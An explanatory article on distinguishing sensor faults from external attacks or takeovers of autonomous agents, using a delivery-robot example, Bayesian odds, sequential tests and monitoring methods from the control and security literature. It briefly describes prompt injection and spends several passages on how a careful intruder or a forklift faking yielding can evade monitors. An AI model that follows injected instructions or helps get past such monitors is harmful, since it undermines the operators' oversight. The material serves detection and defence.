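# Telling a faulty sensor from outside compromise in an AI agent's behaviour

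## The agent, its observer and the competing explanations

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its actions without a person approving each one. Examples include delivery robots, drones and language models that work through software tools. An agent sometimes acts in a way that does not fit its surroundings, such as driving at an obstacle in plain view or opening the inlet of a tank that is already full. The observer, which is the person or system watching the agent, then has to find the cause. The sensors may have failed, leaving the agent to act sensibly on bad information, or someone outside may have corrupted its inputs, its decision rule or its commands.

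A fault and a compromise can look alike for a long time. Between late January and 23 April 2000, the newly installed sewer control system in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, Australia, behaved as if its equipment were failing. Communication dropped out, pumps stopped responding, some alarms sounded falsely while others failed to sound, and pumping stations were found with altered settings. According to CyOTE's *Case Study Maroochy* (2025), the contractor that had installed the system investigated these events as faults but concluded that an insider's intrusions had caused many of them. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, also classify the event as a deliberate attack by someone who knew the system.

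Detecting that something is wrong does not identify the cause. In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress this point about anomaly detectors in power grids with many small sources, such as rooftop solar panels.

### From the world to the action

It helps to break the agent into a chain:

world state → sensor → reading → policy → action

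The world state is how things really are. The sensor turns it into a reading, which is what reaches the agent. For a language-model agent, the sensor is a tool, such as a search engine, and the reading is the text that the tool returns. *Perception of the Environment* (Drasar, 2022), a chapter on software agents that defend computer networks, calls such sources logical sensors, to distinguish them from physical ones like gyroscopes. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each reading.

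Control engineers write the same chain as equations. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of resilience in computer-controlled machines, gives the measurement at step k as y_k = h(x_k, v_k), where x_k is the state and v_k is measurement noise. The controller forms an estimate x̂_k of the state from its past measurements and commands, then issues the command u_k = π(x̂_k, r_k), where r_k is its goal or instruction. The next state is x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), where w_k is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The last equation makes the chain a loop, since each action affects the next state and so the next reading, and a small error can grow as it goes round. In Bulusu's example, a single acoustic tone makes a drone's gyroscope resonate and give biased readings. The bias carries into the state estimate, and the controller destabilises the drone even though it is working as designed.

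If the estimation step counts as part of the policy, the observer has two links to worry about, and one line of probability covers both (the bar means "given"):

P(action | state) = sum over readings of P(reading | state) × P(action | reading)

A sensor fault is an accidental change in the first factor, with the second intact. Causes include wear, bad calibration and a tunnel that cuts a GPS receiver off from its satellites. A sensor attack is a deliberate change in the first factor by an outside party, again with the policy intact. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) gives the examples of false GPS signals, noise aimed at gyroscopes and electromagnetic interference with magnetometers. A takeover replaces the second factor. The intruder may rewrite the policy itself, for instance by modifying the firmware, or may leave it alone and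 overwrite the commands it issues, as when forged messages on a car's internal network steer or brake the car. "External corruption" covers both sensor attacks and takeovers.

| Cause | P(reading given state) | P(action given reading) | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor fault | changed | intact | accident |
| Sensor attack | changed | intact | outside party |
| Takeover | intact | replaced | outside party |

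*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation for the two points of entry when a network joins the controller to the plant (the physical process under control). The controller receives yᵃ = y + a_y in place of the true measurement y, and the plant receives uᵃ = u + a_u in place of the true command u. An attacker who sets only a_y carries out a sensor attack. One who sets a_u has taken over the commands, and one with access to both channels can use false measurements to hide the effect of false commands. Other real cases can also span more than one row of the table. Prompt injection, in which a language-model agent follows instructions that someone has planted in the material it reads, enters through what the agent reads and then redirects what it does.

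The table also leaves out some causes. Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, mark actuator faults and plant faults alongside sensor faults on their diagram of the control loop. A jammed wheel, for example, breaks the link from reading to action without any intruder. Bulusu adds a class in which no part has broken. A drone that takes on a heavier payload needs new control settings, and if nobody updates them it becomes unstable even though every sensor and line of code works as designed. So a change in how the agent responds to its readings is evidence for a takeover only once the observer has accounted for these ordinary causes.

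### A robot at a crossing

Suppose a delivery robot meets crossings that are either clear or blocked. Its reading is correct 95% of the time, whether the crossing is clear or blocked. When the reading is "clear", the robot goes with probability 0.97, waits with probability 0.02 and leaves its route with probability 0.01. When the reading is "blocked", these probabilities are 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01.

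The observer standing at the crossing sees the state of the road and the action, with the reading hidden in between. The rates to expect from a healthy robot therefore mix the two rows of the policy. At a clear crossing the robot usually reads "clear" and goes, and once in a while misreads and (very rarely) goes anyway:

P(go | clear) = 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.9215 + 0.0005 = 0.922

P(go | blocked) = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.97 = 0.0095 + 0.0485 = 0.058

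The same sum gives a waiting rate of 0.068 at clear crossings and 0.932 at blocked ones, and a rate of 0.01 for leaving the route at either. These rates make up the observer's healthy model, the statistical description of the agent when its sensor and policy are intact.

A healthy robot drives into a blocked crossing about once in 17 tries, a probability of 0.058. Misreadings account for 0.0485 of that, or 84%. So in about five cases out of six, a robot that seems to ignore an obstacle has followed its policy for the reading it got.

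### Two ways of not fitting the evidence

The phrase "inconsistent with its observations" can mean that the agent's action does not fit what the observer thinks the agent saw, or that it does not fit the reading the agent actually received. People confuse the two because they assume the sensor works. If they can see that a road is blocked, for example, they conclude that the robot saw it too.

A sensor fault makes the agent's actions inconsistent only with what the observer thinks the agent saw. However bad the readings become, the robot still goes after 97% of "clear" readings and waits after 98% of "blocked" ones. Drasar describes this mechanism in software agents, where accidental or deliberate sensor faults widen the gap between what the agent believes and what is true, until its actions work against its own goals. A sensor attack produces the same inconsistency because it also leaves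 the agent's policy unchanged.

A takeover can make the robot act against its own readings, and someone watching at the crossing may not notice. Suppose the robot misreads a blocked crossing as "clear" and an intruder's command makes it wait. Waiting looks correct from the pavement, but it contradicts the reading. A single event proves little either way, since even a healthy robot crosses after one "blocked" reading in a hundred, so the evidence has to come from how often the robot acts against its readings.

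### What the observer has to work with

Which rates the observer can compute depends on the data, and three kinds recur.

An observer who sees only the robot's actions has to guess what share of crossings are blocked. If one in five is blocked, a healthy robot goes at 0.8 × 0.922 + 0.2 × 0.058 = 0.749 of crossings. If the observer counts 0.60 instead, the cause could be a failing sensor or a takeover, but a healthy robot would also go at 0.60 of crossings in a district where 37% are blocked. Without some knowledge of the roads, the observer cannot tell from the count whether the robot or its surroundings have changed.

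Knowing the true state, perhaps from a camera above each crossing, lets the observer rule out that explanation. The observer can compare the robot's rate at clear crossings with 0.922 and its rate at blocked ones with 0.058. A drop in the first or a rise in the second points to a change somewhere in the chain from sensing the road to driving the wheels. It does not show which link has changed, because each rate depends on both factors of the formula.

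The third kind pairs actions with the agent's own log of readings. The observer can check the policy directly against its action probabilities, which are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 on "clear" and 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 on "blocked". A sensor fault doesn't change these probabilities, but a takeover that alters the robot's responses does. An observer who has the log but doesn't know the state of the road can confirm that the robot obeyed its readings and still have little idea whether the readings were true. The log must also accurately record the readings the robot received, and an intruder who controls the policy may be able to write to the log.

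Ahsan and colleagues found the same division of labour in the power industry, where human analysts combine physical measurements with software logs because neither is enough by itself. They add that this work is slow, and they devote much of their paper to trying to automate part of it.

### Weighing one explanation against another

Once the observer has data, Bayes' rule says how far they should shift belief. In its handiest form the rule works with odds:

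odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Suppose, for illustration, that one robot in a hundred has a sensor stuck at "clear" and the rest are healthy, so the odds of a stuck sensor are 1 to 99 before any evidence. The observer then sees a robot go at a blocked crossing. A robot with a stuck sensor does that with probability 0.97 and a healthy one with probability 0.058, so the likelihood ratio is 0.97 / 0.058, or about 16.7. The odds of a stuck sensor rise to 16.7 to 99, a probability of 14%, so the robot is still probably healthy.

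If the robot proceeds at a second blocked crossing, the ratios multiply to about 280, the odds become 280 to 99 and the probability reaches 74%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that misreadings at the two crossings are independent. If a low sun dazzled the sensor both times, the second event adds much less evidence than the first.

Another possible explanation is that someone has taken over the robot and makes it go at every crossing. The probability of going at a blocked crossing is then 1, compared with 0.97 under the stuck sensor, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1.03. If an attacker instead holds the sensor's reading at "clear" from outside, the ratio to the stuck sensor is exactly 1. The evidence that strongly suggested a problem therefore does little to identify its cause, and the observer has to rely on prior odds. Those odds are hard to estimate because, as Ahsan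 and colleagues point out, serious failures are infrequent, so the records are thin and cover the various faults and attacks very unevenly.

The rule is not limited to toy examples. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* applies Bayesian inference to a map of which sensors feed which parts of the state estimate, and uses anomaly alerts to identify the sensors most likely to be under attack.

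### Two fields and two remedies

Engineers have studied broken sensors and hostile intruders for decades, but mostly in different departments. The control engineers' agreed vocabulary, IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* (IFAC is the International Federation of Automatic Control), defines a fault as an "unpermitted deviation" of some property of the system from its acceptable or usual condition. It defines a residual, the basic tool of fault diagnosis, as an indicator built on the difference between a measurement and the value computed from a model. No adversary appears anywhere in the list. Computer security, for its part, long cared most about keeping secrets. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, described the two communities as having followed "distinct, but convergent paths", and offered a shared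 classification in which malicious acts are one more class of fault. (That wide use of the word survives in some of the literature, Bulusu's survey included. The narrower sense, in which a fault is an accident, is the useful one when the whole question is whether an accident happened.)

The split had a technical reason as well as a social one. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020) says that a fault follows physical laws and the properties of the machine, whereas an intelligent adversary designs an attack, which need not follow the way parts degrade. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) adds that an attacker can also choose to imitate a fault. Methods built to detect worn bearings were not designed for either case.

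Research on fault diagnosis and attack detection has been slow to converge. Xue and colleagues found in 2025 that most studies still treat the two separately. *Safety Graph* (2026) presents what its authors believe to be the first framework to model security, faults and safety together with their interdependencies. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as such a framework, since Li and colleagues had published a joint treatment of fault and attack detection earlier that year. Still, the claim would be odd if the two fields had merged long ago.

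In industrial plants, the response to an alarm depends on whether staff suspect a fault or an attack. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, interviewed 19 researchers, security experts and plant engineers, and 18 of them had neither adopted a way to tell an attack from a fault nor come across even a nearly robust one. The sample is small and informal, and the paper is an opinion piece, but the answers about practice are concrete. Plants keep the process running during a suspected fault and schedule maintenance. If the fault is serious, staff fit spare parts or switch to a redundant line. A plant may shut down for hours if staff suspect an attack.

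Both habits suit the causes they are meant for. Replacing a worn sensor fixes the problem because nobody is working against the repair. An intruder who still has access can corrupt the new sensor as easily as the old one, so the first task is to cut the agent off from whoever is interfering with it. Isolation does nothing for a robot with mud on its lens, which is one reason a wrong diagnosis causes problems whichever way the mistake goes.

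## Testing whether the agent has departed from normal behaviour

Before choosing between repair and isolation, the observer has to decide whether anything is wrong. Even a delivery robot that is working normally sometimes drives into a blocked crossing, so an observer who raised an alarm each time would keep recalling robots that had nothing wrong with them. The observer needs a rule for how much odd behaviour should trigger an alarm.

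### Scoring actions against a hypothesised policy

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents a test of whether an agent's recorded actions fit a hypothesis about its policy. The hypothesis may predict different probabilities at every step, say 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 for three actions and then 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so it is unreliable to count how often each action occurs and compare the total with a fixed target.

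The test turns the record into a score. One of its three scoring functions divides the probability of the chosen action under the hypothesis by that of the most likely action at that step, then averages the results over all steps. At blocked crossings, the robot's healthy model gives 0.932 to waiting, 0.058 to going and 0.01 to leaving the route. Waiting therefore scores 1, going scores 0.058 / 0.932 = 0.06, and leaving the route scores 0.01. A healthy robot averages about 0.94. If the sensor is so worn that it reads "clear" at half of all blocked crossings, the robot goes with probability 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.49, and its average score falls to 0.53.

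A score means little until the observer knows how much it varies among agents that do follow the policy. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy obtain this reference distribution by simulation:

1. At each step of the real history, draw an action from the hypothesised policy. This gives an artificial record â as long as the real record a.
2. Draw N more artificial records in the same way (50 in most of their experiments).
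3. Compare the real record with â through the statistic T = (1/t) Σ_τ Σ_k w_k [z_k(a^τ) − z_k(â^τ)], where z_k is the k-th scoring function, w_k its weight and a^τ the first τ actions of the record. Do the same for each of the N artificial records.
4. Fit a skew-normal curve, a bell curve that may lean to one side, to the N artificial values. Divide its height at the real value by its height at the peak, and reject the hypothesis if the result is below 0.01.

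This ratio of heights serves as an approximate p-value, which is normally the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. On a symmetric bell curve, a 1% cutoff on the ratio is stricter than a 1% cutoff on a true p-value, because the height falls to 1% of the peak about three standard deviations from the centre and only about 0.24% of cases lie farther out.

Rejection means that an agent following the policy would seldom score so far from the usual range. It does not give the probability that someone has changed the policy. That probability also depends on the prior odds, and the calculation includes no alternative explanation. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy want the p-value weighed with other evidence.

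The experiments covered 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, half with a correct hypothesis about the agent's behaviour and half with a wrong one. For agents with randomly generated action probabilities, the test was often correct at close to 100% of steps, whether the agent had 2, 10 or 20 actions. One scoring function, which compares overall action frequencies, did very poorly on wrong hypotheses when used alone, because in the long run all these agents use every action about equally often.

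Agents that adapted to another player were harder to test. The test usually kept a correct hypothesis but rejected wrong ones only some of the time. Some of these agents were decision trees that branch on the other player's moves, and the test can't detect an error in a branch that play never reaches. Accuracy improved a good deal, especially for the trees, when the other player moved at random and so reached more branches. Similarly, a week of clear crossings gives the observer almost no evidence about what the robot does at blocked ones.

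The test also assumes that the observer can work out everything the agent responds to. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy leave random, hidden information to later work and mention robotics as a field where it matters. The model of the healthy robot averages over the readings the robot might have received, so a series of related misreadings, such as those caused by a low sun, could make a healthy robot fail the test.

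### Deciding as the evidence comes in

An observer at the roadside wants to know whether the robot is behaving normally as soon as the evidence allows. But if the observer repeats an ordinary test with a 1% false-alarm rate after every crossing, a healthy robot will eventually fail it because of an unlucky run. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, liken this to p-hacking, which means repeating an analysis until it gives a striking result.

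In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, which is suited to continual checking. The observer chooses two rates to tell apart, updates the likelihood ratio after each observation, and stops when the ratio leaves a fixed band. Here the rates are how often the agent goes at blocked crossings, 0.058 with a healthy sensor and 0.49 with a worn one. Each go multiplies the ratio by 0.49 / 0.058 = 8.45, and any other action multiplies it by 0.51 / 0.942 = 0.541. For a 1% chance of error either way, Wald's limits are 0.99 / 0.01 = 99 and 1/99.

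Suppose the robot goes, waits, goes, waits and goes at five blocked crossings. The ratio moves to 8.4, 4.6, 38.6, 20.9 and 177, so the observer raises the alarm at the fifth. If the robot instead waits at each of the first eight, the ratio drops below 1/99 and the observer declares it healthy. A healthy robot waits at all of the first eight 62% of the time.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes the average length of the test easy to estimate. If the true rate is 0.49, a blocked crossing adds on average

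0.49 × ln 8.45 + 0.51 × ln 0.541 = 1.046 − 0.313 = 0.733 nats

If the robot has departed from normal behaviour, each blocked crossing adds an average of 0.733 nats of evidence, where a nat is the unit of evidence in natural logarithms. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates. The upper limit is ln 99 = 4.6 nats, so Wald's approximation gives an average test length of 0.98 × 4.6 / 0.733, or about 6 blocked crossings. The factor 0.98 allows for the 1% of tests that end at the wrong limit. The exact average is between 7 and 8, because a go adds 2.13 nats at once and the total usually overshoots the limit. For a healthy robot, the approximation gives about 10 blocked crossings.

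Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the sensor's accuracy slips from 95% to 90%, the robot's rate of going at blocked crossings rises only to 0.106. Each crossing then supplies 0.017 nats, so the same formula gives about 260 crossings. Gauthier and colleagues found a matching pattern in a simulated soccer game on a grid, where they mixed a timid strategy into a player's prescribed policy. Detection time grew as 1/ε², where ε is the share of the timid strategy, so halving that share quadrupled the detection time.

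The test extends Wald's to agents whose situation changes from step to step. For a single agent, the observer raises the alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches 1/α, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below α however long the observer watches. The average time to detection is at most (ln(1/α) + C) / KL, where C is the largest change that one action can make to the log ratio and KL is the divergence. With α at 1%, the bound for the worn sensor is (4.6 + 2.1) / 0.733, or about 9 blocked crossings.

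An observer will rarely know in advance to look for a rate of 0.49, so Gauthier and colleagues average the likelihood ratio over a range of plausible alternatives. In a simulated chase between predator and prey, the averaged test still followed the 1/ε² pattern, even though ε was not an input.

Sequential tests also suit language models. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) compares a model with a baseline version by giving both the same prompts, scoring the answers for a property such as toxicity, and accumulating evidence of a difference. *E-valuator* (2025) tests at each step whether an agent's work so far suggests that its final output will be wrong. This differs from testing for a change of policy, because an agent whose policy hasn't changed can still get the answer wrong.

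### When the healthy model is slightly wrong

The rate of 0.058 follows exactly from the robot's assumed probabilities, but a real observer would have to estimate it. The estimate will be slightly wrong, and with enough data a sensitive test will detect that error and reject a robot that is behaving normally. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore describe monitoring a single learned model as uninformative in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026). They instead test a set of plausible models and raise an alarm only when there is evidence against all of them.

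The test can be described as a series of bets. The observer starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it at each step, on terms that would not yield a profit on average under any model in the set. The alarm is raised when the money reaches 1/α. If the observer knows only that a healthy robot's rate of going at blocked crossings lies between 0.04 and 0.08, a suitable bet returns 6.125 times the stake on a go and 0.554 times the stake otherwise. On average, this bet breaks even at a rate of 0.08, since 0.08 × 6.125 + 0.92 × 0.554 = 1, and loses money at lower rates. If the true rate is 0.49, the money grows by an average of 0.587 nats per crossing. It would grow by 0.733 nats if the observer knew the healthy rate exactly, so not knowing it makes detection take about a quarter longer.

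Whether a test detects a change also depends on what it counts. In one example from Kurečka and colleagues, an agent on a line is modelled as moving in its intended direction 75% of the time. A wind raises that to 95% when the agent heads right and lowers it to 55% when it heads left. An observer can detect the wind by counting successes separately for each direction, but not from the overall success rate, which is still 75% if the agent heads each way equally often.

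### Learning the difference from examples

Even when nobody can write down a healthy policy, the observer may have recordings of normal and abnormal behaviour. *Know Your Enemy* (Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion, 2023), a two-page student abstract, reports an early result from a simulated game in which a kicker faces a goalkeeper. Some goalkeepers play normally, and others have learned to confuse the kicker's neural network with strange movements, such as contorting on the ground.

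The classifier had to tell which kind of goalkeeper was playing, using only data from the kicker. One version received the kicker's observations, 384 numbers that include the goalkeeper's joint angles and the position of the ball. The other received the 128 activations that these observations produced in the kicker's network. The best standard method reached about 71% accuracy on single time steps. A long short-term memory network, which carries information forward through a sequence, reached about 98% on whole episodes.

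A goalkeeper on the ground at one instant may have dived for the ball, but one that keeps writhing there is easier to recognise as abnormal. A sequence preserves that difference and lets weak evidence from many moments add up. However, Caulfield Curley and colleagues changed both the type of classifier and the length of the input, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of using a sequence.

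The live detector averaged its last 35 predictions and could return "unsure". Using observations, it identified about 90% of adversarial cases and 98% of normal ones, and returned "unsure" for all the rest. When the kicker responded to an alarm by replacing the goalkeeper's current position with its starting position, the kicker's average win rate rose from 55% to 72%.

These results depend on having labelled examples of both behaviours. Someone monitoring a delivery robot is unlikely to have recordings of how it would behave under the next intruder's control. The classifier had no category for a normal goalkeeper with a failed sensor, so even a confident "adversarial" label would not rule out a fault.

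### Neighbours that the observer cannot see

An agent may also be responding properly to something the observer cannot see. *Distributed Intrusion Detection for the Security of Societies of Robots* (Fagiolini, Dini and Bicchi, 2011) gives the example of a warehouse with driverless forklifts. Each travels at full speed but slows down to give way when another approaches on a crossing path from its right. One forklift carries a monitor, a program that checks whether its neighbours follow this rule. If the monitor detects a neighbour slowing down with no other vehicle in sight, an alarm could be false, because the neighbour may be yielding to a third forklift outside the monitor's view.

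The monitor works backwards from the neighbour's behaviour. It predicts the neighbour's path for each action the rule might require, here driving at full speed or slowing down, and finds which prediction matches the measured path. If the neighbour has slowed, the rule implies that a vehicle is in the give-way zone. If the visible part of the zone is empty, that vehicle must be in the hidden part. If the neighbour has kept its speed, the hidden part must be empty. In a simulation with six forklifts, one monitor correctly inferred the presence of a forklift it could not see.

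Under this method the monitor raises an alarm only when no arrangement of hidden vehicles would make the behaviour proper. For example, slowing down would count as a violation if the monitor could see the whole zone and found it empty. In an earlier paper, *Decentralized Intrusion Detection For Secure Cooperative Multi–Agent Systems*, Fagiolini, Valenti and colleagues had the monitor start from the smallest possible number of hidden neighbours. It adds one at a time, up to the most that could physically fit, and raises an alarm if no number would make the behaviour proper.

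An intruder can exploit this tolerance. The 2011 paper describes an attack in which a forklift slows down as if another were approaching, although nothing is near it. The monitor infers that there is a vehicle it cannot see. It cannot check this inference alone, but another monitor with a different view might be able to.

The method tests only whether a hidden vehicle is possible, so it allows that explanation however many times it is needed. An observer with traffic records can also estimate how likely the explanation is. Suppose the hidden part of the zone contains a vehicle a fifth of the time, independently at each crossing. The probability that a forklift obeying the rule would have reason to slow at five such crossings in a row is then 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125.

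### Why an alarm does not identify the cause

Fagiolini and colleagues count any robot that breaks the rules as an intruder, whether it failed spontaneously or was maliciously reprogrammed, so their alarm covers both explanations by definition. The sequential test compares the healthy rate with a particular alternative, but an alarm doesn't confirm that alternative. If the robot's true rate of going at blocked crossings is 0.3, each crossing still adds, on average, about 0.21 nats in favour of 0.49 over 0.058, so the test will usually favour 0.49 even though neither rate is right.

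Even if the rate were known to be exactly 0.49, it could have several causes. A worn sensor could produce it by reading "clear" at half of all blocked crossings, and an attacker could produce it by forcing the same false readings. An intruder could also produce it without touching the sensor by ordering the robot across at 46% of blocked crossings, since 0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 0.058 = 0.49. Data from more blocked crossings will strengthen the case against the healthy model but won't help distinguish between these causes.

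## What behaviour a faulty sensor can and cannot produce

A broken sensor can make the delivery robot go or wait at the wrong crossings, but it can't make the robot do something that no sensor reading would lead it to do. So an observer can sometimes rule out a sensor fault without knowing how the sensor might have broken.

### The range open to a sensor fault

Take the blocked crossings alone. A faulty sensor gives the reading "clear" at some share q of them and "blocked" at the rest, and the observer doesn't know q. The policy is intact, so the robot responds to each reading as it always did:

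P(action | blocked) = q × P(action | "clear") + (1 − q) × P(action | "blocked")

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two rows of the policy. With more readings it has more terms, but the weights are still non-negative and add up to 1. A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest values being averaged, so whatever the fault, the robot's rate of going must lie between 0.01 and 0.97, and its rate of waiting between 0.02 and 0.98. The rate of leaving the route is 0.01 after either reading, so no sensor fault can change it.

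Suppose the observer counts 12 departures from the route in 100 crossings. If the chance of a departure is 1% at each crossing, the probability of 12 or more is about 5 in 10 billion. The observer can calculate this without a camera above the crossings, because the rate is the same whether the road is clear or blocked. A run of related misreadings caused by a low sun doesn't affect the result either, because the chance of a departure is the same after every reading. The calculation assumes that one departure doesn't make the next more likely, and that the healthy rate is 1%. If the healthy rate were 3%, the probability would be about 1 in 21,000.

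A rate of going at half of all blocked crossings is well inside the range a faulty sensor can produce. Solving 0.01 + 0.96q = 0.50 gives q = 0.51, so a sensor that returns "clear" or "blocked" roughly at random would explain this rate.

If an agent's behaviour falls outside the range a faulty sensor can produce, a sensor fault alone can't explain it. Neither can an attack on the sensor alone, because the range doesn't depend on why the readings changed. A takeover becomes more likely, as do ordinary causes that affect how readings lead to action, such as a jammed wheel.

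Behaviour inside the range a faulty sensor can produce doesn't prove that the sensor is at fault. An intruder who orders the robot across at 46% of blocked crossings makes it go at 49% of them, the same rate as with a worn sensor. These orders also override some of the robot's decisions to leave the route, so its rate of leaving falls from 1% to 0.54%. That is outside the range, but the difference is so small that Wald's sequential test would need about 3,500 blocked crossings on average to detect it. A more careful intruder could make the robot go in 46% of the cases where it would have waited, without changing its decisions to leave the route. The robot would then go at 49% of blocked crossings and leave the route at 1%, exactly as with a worn sensor, so no number of crossings could distinguish the two explanations.

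### When the range is too wide to help

A sensor fault can produce readings that never occurred while the sensor was healthy. Suppose the robot's software has a third reading, "no image", which makes the robot pull off the route with probability 0.90. The rate of leaving the route can now be anything from 0.01 to 0.90. A camera that fails at 12.4% of crossings would produce the 12 departures in 100, since 0.124 × 0.90 + 0.876 × 0.01 = 0.12. An observer who had never seen the robot receive "no image" would have wrongly ruled out a sensor fault.

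The observer needs a list of every reading a broken sensor could deliver, and needs to know how the policy responds to each. Records of normal operation won't supply all of this, but feeding chosen readings to the policy can fill some of the gaps. If the robot has a memory, the list must also cover histories of readings, because the same reading may lead to different actions depending on the readings before it.

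The test has no power when, for every action, some sensor reading makes the agent nearly certain to take it. Any mixture of actions could then result from some fault. A robot that steers from camera images may be close to this case, because for almost any action, a damaged camera might produce an image that leads the robot to take it. The observer can still ask whether a plausible fault would produce those images often enough to explain the robot's actions, but the answer depends on assumptions about how cameras fail.

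### Testing the range on a limited sample

The observer can check the range by eye with two readings and three actions, but with many of each it helps to give every action a score. For any choice of scores, an agent with an intact policy can't average more than the highest average that a single reading would produce. Scoring a departure as 1 and everything else as 0 gives the limit of 0.01 used above. If behaviour lies outside the range, some choice of scores will give it an average above the limit for those scores. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can find that choice.

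Observed rates also vary by chance, so the observer must decide whether a small excess over the limit is real. *Inference for Large-Scale Linear Systems with Known Coefficients* (Fang, Shaikh and colleagues, 2020) gives a test for whether a set of linear equations has a solution with no negative values. The weighted-average condition has this form, with the policy's probabilities as the known coefficients and the sensor's unknown reading rates as the solution. In large samples, the test wrongly rules out such a solution at no more than the rate the observer has chosen.

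If the observer has only estimated the policy from past records, the coefficients are uncertain too. *Testing the Solvability of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (2025) includes a procedure for estimated coefficients, and *Inference for Linear Systems with Unknown Coefficients* (Bai, Tabord-Meehan and Shaikh, 2026) gives another, which splits the sample. With either of these methods from econometrics, the observer still has to list the possible readings.

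### What a log of readings adds

The careful intruder goes unnoticed because the observer sees only the state of the road and the robot's action. With an accurate log of the readings, the observer can detect the takeover, because a robot with only a sensor fault still proceeds after only 1% of "blocked" readings.

When the intruder makes the robot go at blocked crossings in 46% of the cases where it would have waited, the robot goes after about 46% of the "blocked" readings it gets there. Going after such a reading is 46 times as likely under this takeover as under a sensor fault, so two instances multiply the odds of a takeover rather than a fault by more than 2,000. With a working sensor, two would occur within about five blocked crossings on average.

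Normal responses to the logged readings are weaker evidence. They fit a sensor fault, but they don't rule out a takeover, because an intruder might wait for a particular delivery before interfering with the robot's responses.

### Testing whether an agent uses its information well

Economists face a similar problem with people. A shopper who chooses the worse of two products may have misjudged them or may prefer that one. Caplin and Martin (2011), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, point out that for any behaviour, some distorted view of reality could justify it, so a theory of imperfect perception needs a restriction before anyone can test it. Their restriction is rational expectations, which means that people may perceive the world badly but understand how their perceptions relate to the consequences of their choices.

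Under this assumption, choices are optimal given some private information if and only if they satisfy a condition called "no improving action switches". In the notation of Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, every action a and every alternative â must satisfy

Σ_ω P(a, ω) u(a, ω) ≥ Σ_ω P(a, ω) u(â, ω)

Here ω is the state of the world, P(a, ω) is the share of all occasions on which the state is ω and the agent takes action a, and u is the utility of the result. The left side is what the agent gained on the occasions when it chose a. The right side is what it would have gained by choosing â on all those occasions instead. If the right side is larger, the agent could have done better without learning anything new.

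An agent can make many mistakes and still satisfy the condition. Caplin and colleagues reanalyse an experiment in which people had to judge whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls were red. At the lowest reward, the shares of all trials were:

| Answer | 49 were red | 51 were red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "49" | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| "51" | 0.13 | 0.30 |

These people were wrong a third of the time, but each answer was right more often than wrong, so switching to the other answer would not have helped.

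Suppose that half of all crossings are blocked. Going when the road is clear and waiting when it is blocked are each worth 1, and the opposite choices are worth 0. Leaving departures aside for now, the condition requires the robot to go at least as often at clear crossings as at blocked ones, and to wait at least as often at blocked crossings as at clear ones. The healthy robot easily satisfies both requirements.

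Suppose a technician has connected the sensor the wrong way round, so that it reports "blocked" at 95% of clear crossings and "clear" at 95% of blocked ones. The robot doesn't know this, and it goes at 92.2% of blocked crossings and 5.8% of clear ones. Replacing every go with a wait would raise the value of those choices from 0.029 to 0.461 per crossing. The robot therefore fails the condition, even though its policy is intact and both rates are within the range for a sensor fault.

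The robot fails because it doesn't have rational expectations. If it knew that its sensor was inverted, it would go after "blocked" readings and would again choose well. The condition tests whether an agent makes good use of its information, including its knowledge of how reliable that information is. The weighted-average test asks only whether the agent responds to its readings as before. The two tests can give opposite results:

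| Case | Rate of going when clear | Rate of going when blocked | Inside the range for a sensor fault | Satisfies "no improving action switches" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy robot | 0.922 | 0.058 | Yes | Yes |
| Inverted sensor | 0.058 | 0.922 | Yes | No |
| Intruder turns 46% of waits at blocked crossings into goes | 0.922 | 0.49 | Yes | Yes |
| Intruder raises departures to 12% of crossings | 0.820 | 0.052 | No | Yes |

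The last column compares only going and waiting. If leaving the route is worth nothing, even the healthy robot fails the full condition, because going instead of leaving would be right half the time.

A sensor can make the robot fail the condition without being inverted. If 80% of crossings are clear, the robot fails once its sensor's accuracy falls below about 81%. At that point a "blocked" reading is more likely to be a mistake than a real obstacle, and a robot that knew this would ignore the reading and cross. An observer who treated every failure to meet the condition as a sign of takeover would isolate robots that only needed a new sensor.

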